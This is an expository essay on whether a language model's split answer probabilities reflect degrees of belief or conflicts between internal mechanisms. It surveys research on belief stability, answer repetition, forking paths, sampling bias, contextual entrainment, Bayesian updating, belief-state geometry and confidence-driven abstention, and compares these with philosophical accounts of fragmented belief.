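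The measure can show that a belief is fragile, but it isn't suited to finding a conflict between two answers, because it counts every assumption equally. If a model doesn't reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia", that claim is one of perhaps a thousand assumptions, so it can lower the stability of the belief in Canberra by only about 0.001. Most of the instability must come from claims about other subjects, which should have no bearing on *P*. Like sensitivity to wording, this is a problem for the credence reading, but it doesn't point to a particular rival mechanism.

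Some of the instability may also come from the probes. The same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, but Dies and colleagues note that they used the same claims and probing method for every model, so this agreement need not come from how the models organise their beliefs. Estimating the conditional probabilities another way gave similar rankings but much higher values, so the meaning of a stability of 0.7 depends on the estimation method.

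### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Some questions have several right answers, like the earlier request to name any president. Asked to name an Australian city, a model could give Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.40 and be right every time. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, make the distinction precise by comparing the model's distribution *P* with *P*\*, the distribution of an ideal model that lacks no knowledge:

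$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) = H(P^*) + \text{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy *H*(*P*\*) is the variation that even the ideal model would show, and the KL divergence is what the actual model adds through ignorance. Suppose the actual model names Canberra 60% of the time and the other city 40%. If the ideal model would do the same, the entropy is 0.67 nats and the divergence is zero. If the question asks for the capital, the ideal model always answers Canberra, so the entropy is zero and the divergence is 0.51 nats. The actual model lacks knowledge only in the second case.

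However, nobody has access to the ideal distribution. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that separates the two kinds of uncertainty using the model's own responses. The experimenter puts one possible answer in the prompt, repeats it, and measures how far its probability rises. If the model knows several right answers, the repetition adds no useful information. When the question asks for any Australian city, for example, repeating "Sydney" five times gives the model no reason to favor it, so its probability should stay near 40%. A model that is unsure of Australia's capital can treat the repeated answer as a hint, so Sydney's probability should rise. If the model firmly knows that the capital is Canberra, the repetition should have little effect.

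Jeripity Venkata's results fit this reasoning, since two models' answers followed a false sentence more often on obscure subjects. However, that study didn't repeat the answer.

But copying can raise a repeated answer's probability even if the model doesn't treat the repetition as a hint. Suppose each repetition adds 0.5 to Sydney's logit, regardless of the question. After four repetitions, a model that started with a logit lead of 4 for Canberra over Sydney still gives Canberra 88%, while a model that started with a lead of 0.4 gives it only 17%. This result mostly reflects the original lead, which was already visible in the output, even though the test appears to separate knowledge from ignorance. If the question were to name any Australian city, the same copying would raise Sydney from 40% to 83%, and the test would make a model that knew several right answers look ignorant.

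The kind of prompt may also affect how strongly copying builds up. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) tracked the probabilities of text that a model repeated over ten cycles. When the repetition arose in ordinary text, the probabilities were high from the start. With prompts designed for in-context learning, they started much lower and rose steeply in the early cycles. A fair version of the test would therefore compare questions in the same format and check how much repetition raises the probability of an answer that the model has no reason to believe.

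Naming an answer once may have little effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), researchers put a model's own answer back into the prompt and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. The stated confidence changed by at most 0.022. This is a milder test because the model already favoured that answer.

If repetition only raises Sydney's logit, it can't distinguish conflict from weak evidence, and neither can steering that acts directly on a logit. But the experiments with pictures and names showed that a false statement can also weaken recall. If the prompt added 0.5 to Sydney's logit and halved the push for Canberra, Canberra's probability would fall to 21% in the conflict case and 43% in the weak-evidence case.

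### Forks in longer answers

When a model writes several sentences before its answer, each run produces different text, so the runs no longer share one computation. The final answer may then depend on a word chosen much earlier. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find such words.

They first had the model write one response, always choosing the likeliest token. Then they went back to each position *t* in that text, took every alternative token *w* with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from it. A second model extracted the final answers. Let *o*ₜ,𝓌(*a*) be the probability that a continuation from token *w* ends in answer *a*. The outcome distribution at position *t* is the average over the possible tokens:

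$$o_t(a) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text before } t)\; o_{t,w}(a)$$

For example, a model reasoning about Australia's capital might be equally likely to continue with "planned" or "largest". If 90% of the continuations from "planned" and 30% of those from "largest" end in Canberra, the outcome distribution gives Canberra 0.60 before either word is sampled. Afterwards it gives Canberra 0.90 if the word was "planned" and 0.30 if it was "largest".

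In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led the outcome distribution until the 34th token, where the response named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Nearly all continuations from that point gave Sara as the answer. Other forks occurred at apparently trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket that changed the leading answer to a mathematics problem.

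Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to look for sudden changes within responses to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% for MMLU questions and 32% for HotpotQA, the dataset with the actress question. They found none in a simple coin-tracking task.

Estimates from 30 continuations are noisy, though. If the true probability of an answer stayed at 0.60, neighbouring estimates would still differ by more than 0.13 about a third of the time. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 continuations per alternative token or sentence, and with 1,000 for two of the questions. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size.

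With this much sampling, most of the fluctuations disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed abruptly at a few forks. The remaining differences between estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as random sampling error should. The forks are therefore real, but much of the apparent sensitivity to small words was sampling noise. Both models were small, and it isn't known whether larger ones behave the same way.

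Forks make both high and low probabilities harder to interpret. Once the response has named Mia Sara, a probability near 1 for her as the final answer mainly shows that the model stays consistent with what it has written. A 60–40 split across complete responses could come from an early choice between two words that have no obvious connection with the answer, and there might be no single point where the probabilities split 60–40. Such a fork isn't in itself evidence of two mechanisms, because a single process that always follows the preceding text would also produce it. To find out whether mechanisms conflict, researchers would have to examine the network at the fork.

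### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

If shares of answers express degrees of belief, a model that believes a coin is fair should name heads in about half of its simulated flips, but models do this badly. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to produce 0 or 1 with a stated probability. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 separate requests for each. The gap between the share of 1s and the stated probability, averaged over four ways of describing the task, was about 0.20 for every model.

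Llama-3.1-70B was much better at recognising distributions than at sampling from them. It could usually reject a wrong claim about the probability behind 100 computer-generated flips, but its own flips were biased towards 1. The average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and 0.12 with the best wording, which gave both probabilities. No single wording was best for all four models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

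Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more extreme gap. When they asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, though it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. When they reversed the percentages, it chose only B. Raising the temperature couldn't fix the samples. In some tests, the two leading logits differed by more than 14 nats, and turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5, but the service allowed at most 2.

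The model's ability to describe the 70–30 distribution is weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt contained the numbers. A second test by Jang and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and asked GPT-4o either to answer as 100 different people or to estimate the distribution of answers directly. The direct estimates were closer to the real results. Their total variation distance from those results (half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share) was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the simulated people.

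Newer models have the same difficulty. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate requests each, and ten of the models failed on every distribution. Their test is strict, since a model that gave an answer 74% of the time when the target was 70% would fail, but the errors in the other studies are far larger than four percentage points. However, in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), some models that had seen data from a distribution produced samples that closely matched it.

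Post-training seems to make models worse at matching a target distribution. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. The average distance from the target was 0.19 or 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. For OLMo-2, the distance rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Gu and colleagues saw a similar difference in output probabilities. When asked for a random digit, a post-trained OLMo-3 model put 69% on the digit 3, while its base model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

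Simulated coin flips are a problem for the view that an answer's share of the samples is the model's credence in it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "heads" in 85% of its simulated flips. If that share were a credence, the model's credence in heads would be 0.85. If its output also gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the two numbers can't both be its credence in heads. The share probably isn't a belief about coins at all, just as someone who always says 7 when asked for a random number needn't think that 7 is more likely to come up.

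A defender of the credence reading could reply that a model asked to flip a coin has to do something, whereas a model asked for Australia's capital has to say what is true. The distinction is fair, and the good calibration of base models on factual questions supports it. But it means that the share of samples giving an answer is evidence of the model's credence only for kinds of question where something else connects share and credence. One could test for that connection by asking a model for its probability that Canberra is the capital and then offering it bets on the answer. If it names Canberra in 60% of samples but gives a probability of 95% and bets accordingly, 95% is the better estimate of its credence.

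## Can conflict between mechanisms amount to a degree of belief?

On the combined reading, a split answer is both a credence and the result of competing mechanisms. Calling it a credence describes what it does, which is change with evidence and guide choices, while describing the mechanisms explains how the network produces it. Similarly, an old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. Its shape results from two opposing forces and also indicates the temperature. On this reading, the pushes towards Canberra and Sydney settle at 60–40, and that balance is the model's credence.

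But most balances of forces don't measure anything. In a tug-of-war, the position of the rope depends on how hard each team pulls, and nobody would take it for a degree of belief. The thermostat's strip is different because its shape changes reliably with the temperature and the heating responds to it. For a balance between mechanisms to count as a credence, something must similarly make it answer to evidence. That suggests three conditions:

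- The strength of each mechanism matches how reliable it is in that kind of case.
- New evidence shifts the balance in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.
- The rest of the system uses the balance as a measure of confidence.

People's credences meet these conditions only roughly, so a model's needn't meet them perfectly either.

### Does a mechanism's strength match its reliability?

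Suppose a cue favours one of two cities and is right 80% of the time. If the model has no other information, the mechanism that responds to the cue should add log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, to that city's log-odds. Pretraining could teach the mechanism to add about this amount, because adding too much or too little raises the loss.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found something similar in small transformers that they trained on artificial tasks. In one task, each sequence was a series of balls from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model had to predict the next ball. A model can memorise the training urns and work out which one the sequence probably came from, or it can ignore them and go by the balls seen so far. A weighted average of the two methods' predictions, *M* and *G*, described the models' output very well:

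$$p(\text{next ball}) = w\,M + (1 - w)\,G$$

Suppose every training urn held either 20% or 80% red balls, and 6 of the first 10 balls were red. The memorising method gives red a probability of about 0.76 and the counting method about 0.58, so a model with *w* = 0.5 would give it 0.67.

In this account, *w* depends on how well each method predicts the training data, with a penalty for complexity. A method's influence therefore partly depends on its reliability, as the combined reading requires. But *w* is one number for the whole model at a given stage of training, so it couldn't make recall count for more on questions about France than on questions about Australia.

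Training also can't match strength to reliability if the data never show which of two cues is more reliable. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained transformers with 26 million parameters on documents in an artificial language. Each document assigned an item the same value several times, then a new value once, and ended with a query for the current value. The most recent value was always the rarest too, so a model could find it by recency or by rarity. To test which cue the models used, Liao and Liang swapped the counts, so that the old value appeared once and the new one several times. The correct answer stayed the same, but a model that relied on rarity should now move towards the old value.

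They trained three models with different random seeds in each of 25 settings, and all 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate. Yet models from the same setting often relied on different cues. In one setting, the swap moved the log-odds in the direction that rarity predicts in 9.8% of documents for one seed, 47.7% for another and 97.7% for the third. In 13 of the 25 settings, the seeds differed by more than 30 percentage points. The training data did affect the average reliance on rarity, which was generally higher when old values appeared more often. But the data had a much more consistent effect on when models learned to look up the right item at all. This took about 4,200 to 6,100 training steps on average when old values appeared three times, but only about 400 when they appeared 16 times.

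So the training data don't always determine which cue prevails. The loss can favour one cue over another only where the two disagree. Text about capitals contains many cases where fame and fact disagree, including Australia, Canada and Turkey, so training should weaken the influence of fame to some extent. But where the text doesn't determine the cues' relative strength, a 60–40 split could be an accident of the random seed, and a second model trained on the same text might favour Sydney. A defender of the combined reading could reply that evidence doesn't fix people's prior beliefs either, and that two reasonable people may start from different ones. Still, a reasonable person would hedge between two rules when nothing in the evidence separates them, whereas some of these models firmly favoured opposite rules.

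A more direct problem is that some mechanisms respond to things that aren't evidence. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short context before a question and measured the logits of GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Any word in the context became more likely as the answer, even a single random word such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words usually had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the context, and these could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 with it. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment.

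In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the capital of Nigeria after reading "The capital city of Germany is Moscow." The first token of "Abuja" led "Moscow" by a logit difference of only 2.00, which is an 88–12 split if we consider just those two. Its lead over "Berlin", which the context didn't mention, was only 0.86, or 70–30. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads raised the leads to 7.79 over "Moscow" and 7.54 over "Berlin", making both negligible, so nearly all their support had come from a sentence unrelated to Nigeria.

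That was an extreme case. Across the capital-city questions, distracting contexts reduced the correct answer's average lead from 10.76 to 7.69, which still leaves hardly any doubt. But if the answer were split, with Canberra at 60%, the same reduction would lower Canberra to about 6%.

Entrainment may be sensible for a model that predicts text, since words tend to recur, but the balance would then be at best a credence about text. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". This result is awkward even if the balance is a credence about text, because a reader who noticed the mistake would trust the text less.

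Models also respond unevenly to direct information about reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models four-option exam questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

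$$\log\frac{3r}{1 - r}$$

A hint from a source that is right 90% of the time should produce a shift of 3.3. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should produce no shift, and a hint from a less accurate source should lower the probability of the suggested answer. But the Qwen and Gemma models moved substantially towards the suggested answer when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. Hints that an answer was *not* correct did lower its probability, so the models could respond to negative information when it was stated more simply.

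Larger models differ from one another on this point. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with wrong suggestions from sources with a stated reliability of 20%, 50% or 90%. It reports that Claude and Gemma followed the suggestions more readily at 90%, while GPT's behaviour changed little and Qwen followed them at similar rates throughout. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when the source's stated reliability was 20% but gave it up when it was 90%.

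The strength of the model's own memory should matter too. Jeripity Venkata showed five models a single contrary statement without first asking for their own answer. Four followed it almost equally often whatever their initial certainty, at rates of 97% to 100% for the facts with the lowest certainty and 94% to 99% for those with the highest. But rates this close to 100% left little room for a difference to appear.

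### Does the balance follow the evidence?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026) treats a model's output as a belief that both prompts and steering can change. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they put up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted the character. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from that character with varying strength.

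Their formula gives the log-odds that the model will answer in character:

$$\log o(c \mid x) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

The formula adds three terms. The first, *b*, is the log of the prior odds, meaning how readily the model takes on the character *c* with no examples. The second is the evidence from the *N* examples in the prompt *x*, where γ sets how much the examples count and α makes each additional one count for less. The third is the effect of steering with strength *m*, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as a change in the prior.

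For example, suppose *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when √*N* = 4, so 16 examples are enough to make an answer in character as likely as not. Steering that adds 1 reduces this to nine examples, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the general formula for this crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

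Predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths that the researchers left out when fitting the formula.

The fit is impressive, and it wasn't guaranteed. Li, Chen and Tong found that the effects of intervening on several attention heads weren't additive, but here the effects of context and steering were. This suggests that both act on a single quantity, at least within the range tested. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

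But a good fit doesn't show that the quantity is a credence. Softmax turns any difference between two logits into a probability along the same S-shaped curve. We could call *b* a default push, the second term a push from copying examples and the third a push from steering, and the formula would then describe a conflict between mechanisms with the same predictions. The researchers also estimated *b* and γ from the behaviour they wanted to explain. If a model gave its examples twice as much weight as it should, γ would double and the fit would be just as good. So the formula describes how the balance moves, but a good fit doesn't show that it moves by the right amount. The "belief" is also about which character to play, so a model could switch characters while its beliefs about facts stayed the same.

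The form of an update proves little, because a model's probabilities can shift as Bayes' rule prescribes even when the evidence is worthless. Guo and colleagues found that a given source shifted the suggested answer's log-odds by roughly the same amount on average, whatever the answer's initial probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, a fixed piece of evidence also shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the initial probability. A shift of 1.0, for example, raises a probability of 50% to 73% and one of 10% to 23%. The pattern held even for the hint "my dog thinks the answer is (C)", which is no evidence about the answer to an exam question.

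Another test of updating compares the shift that Bayes' rule requires with the shift that occurs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that the two corresponded better in larger pretrained models, with a correlation of 0.906 between this consistency and the logarithm of model size. However, all the models updated too little. If a model always moved half as far as Bayes' rule required, its shifts would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. But if the rule required a shift of 2.0 in log-odds from 50–50, the model would end at 73% instead of 88%.

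Models also sometimes update on things that add little evidence. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gives examples where repeating an assertion in the prompt changed a model's answer, and argues that the effect levels off with more repetitions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in games against an opponent, models' internal beliefs initially followed Bayes' rule much better than their stated beliefs did, but that updating got worse as the interaction went on. A model's stated beliefs may therefore understate how well its internal states follow the evidence.

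### Can a transformer contain a Bayesian belief?

The best evidence that a network can hold such a belief comes from very small models. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer sees only the tokens and keeps a list η of probabilities for the hidden states. After token *x*, it updates the list by

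$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing *x* while moving from one state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One example process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, in that order. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore believes to degree 2/3 that a random digit comes next and to degree 1/3 that the fixed 0 does.

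This process also shows that different beliefs can produce the same output. Before seeing anything, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances because it doesn't know the position. After seeing "01", it knows the position and that a random digit comes next, so it again gives 0 and 1 equal chances.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one process in the experiments, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for this shape in the 64-dimensional residual stream of a transformer trained on that process, and found a close match. The match developed during training. It held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

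A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The transformer still represented the differences between them, though the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The internal states were thus closer to beliefs about the hidden state than to lists of next-token probabilities.

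Attention heads may build these beliefs together. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues report that heads in similar transformers each carry out part of a Bayesian update, in parallel (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025). This is what the combined reading describes, because the belief consists of contributions from separate components and still approximately follows the evidence.

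These results show that a transformer can work this way, but not that a large model does so with facts about capitals. The processes had few hidden states and the training data contained only their output, so tracking those states was the whole task. A regression also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

### Does anything use the balance?

The final log-odds exist only after the last layer, so no other component can use them in the same pass. When the model writes later tokens, it can use intermediate states from earlier positions but not the final logits, and the printed word "Canberra" is the same whether its probability was 0.60 or 0.99. The model can therefore use the log-odds as a measure of confidence only if some earlier state carries the same information.

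One way to test this is to let models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They used the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, as the measure of the model's confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

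GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty or topic. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, and the fitted curve implies that at 60% it would decline about 70% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers told models to decline below a stated level of confidence, and the models' behaviour depended on both that level and their earlier confidence. This is close to what we would expect if a model compared an internal measure of confidence with a threshold. However, Gemma 3 27B rarely declined under the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

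Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma with a vector for high or low confidence, which changed the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to confidence moving between the fifth option, which was to decline, and the real answers. But their measure of that movement includes the probability of the fifth option. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so a rise in that probability leads almost directly to more declining. They also derived the vector from questions where the gap between the best answer and the fifth option was large or small, so it may have made the model more or less inclined to choose "5" without changing how sure it was of the answer.

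The models' stated confidence, which the researchers asked for separately, also helped predict when the models would abstain, even after controlling for output probabilities. Activations just before the answer contained information that neither measure fully captured. The state that guides abstention may therefore overlap with the balance between the answers without being identical to it.

Nobody seems to have shown that changing one of two identified mechanisms changes a model's overall confidence. In the conflict case, removing the mechanism that favors Sydney raises the probability of Canberra from 60% to 92%. If the model uses the balance between the mechanisms as a measure of confidence, it should then decline to answer less often, accept worse odds on Canberra and hedge less when it writes a full sentence. It should also become surer that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra. If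 only the probabilities of the two city names changed, the balance would be a feature of the output and play little part in the model's thinking.

### Uncertain or divided?

Some philosophers argue that a mind can hold conflicting beliefs without being uncertain. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that he once believed Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis says his beliefs were divided into fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

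Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021). They describe a mind by listing what information it has available for each purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. A single list of that person's beliefs would have to include or omit the fact that "dreamt" ends in "mt", and both would be misleading.

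The table applies the idea to Canberra, with a believer who is uncertain and one who is divided.

| Situation | Credence of the uncertain believer | Credence of the divided believer |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a quiz about capitals | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Booking a trip to see Australia's parliament | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The divided believer is nearly certain in both situations and never has a credence of 0.60. Averaging the two numbers would misdescribe both the quiz answer and the flight to Sydney.

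Contributions that add up within one pass are not fragments in this sense. A fragment guides behaviour by itself when the situation calls for it, whereas both pushes affect the output every time the network runs. Many contributions are also too partial to be beliefs. For example, a component that raises every city's logit does not amount to a belief about Australia. Nor are the components' roles fixed, since some of the heads that Li, Chen and Tong examined began pushing the opposite way when the false statement became more persuasive. Opposing pushes in one pass are more like considerations that a single person weighs, so the combined reading remains possible.

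Fragments are easier to find by comparing different passes. The model in the rewording example, whose answer changes with the wording, is divided in Lewis's sense, and it could be even if one mechanism produced every answer. In the buildings experiment, Gemma-3-12B's answer similarly depended on whether it saw a picture of the building or read its name. Longer answers can also diverge between runs, because each run continues confidently from what it has already written.

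*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes contradictions within a model's memory as a source of uncertainty and measures them with semantic entropy, the entropy of the model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning. With a single wording of the question, this entropy is high for the uncertain model but only about 0.1 nats for the divided one, so semantic entropy would fail to detect the model whose beliefs contradict each other.

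Lewis gave up his inconsistent beliefs once he considered them together, and a model may do something similar. The incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured nearly vanished when the model gave all its probabilities in one response. For Australia, one could put the quiz question and the travel question in the same prompt. A divided model should then resolve the contradiction between its answers and settle on one city. An uncertain model should stay near 0.60, since it has no contradiction to resolve.
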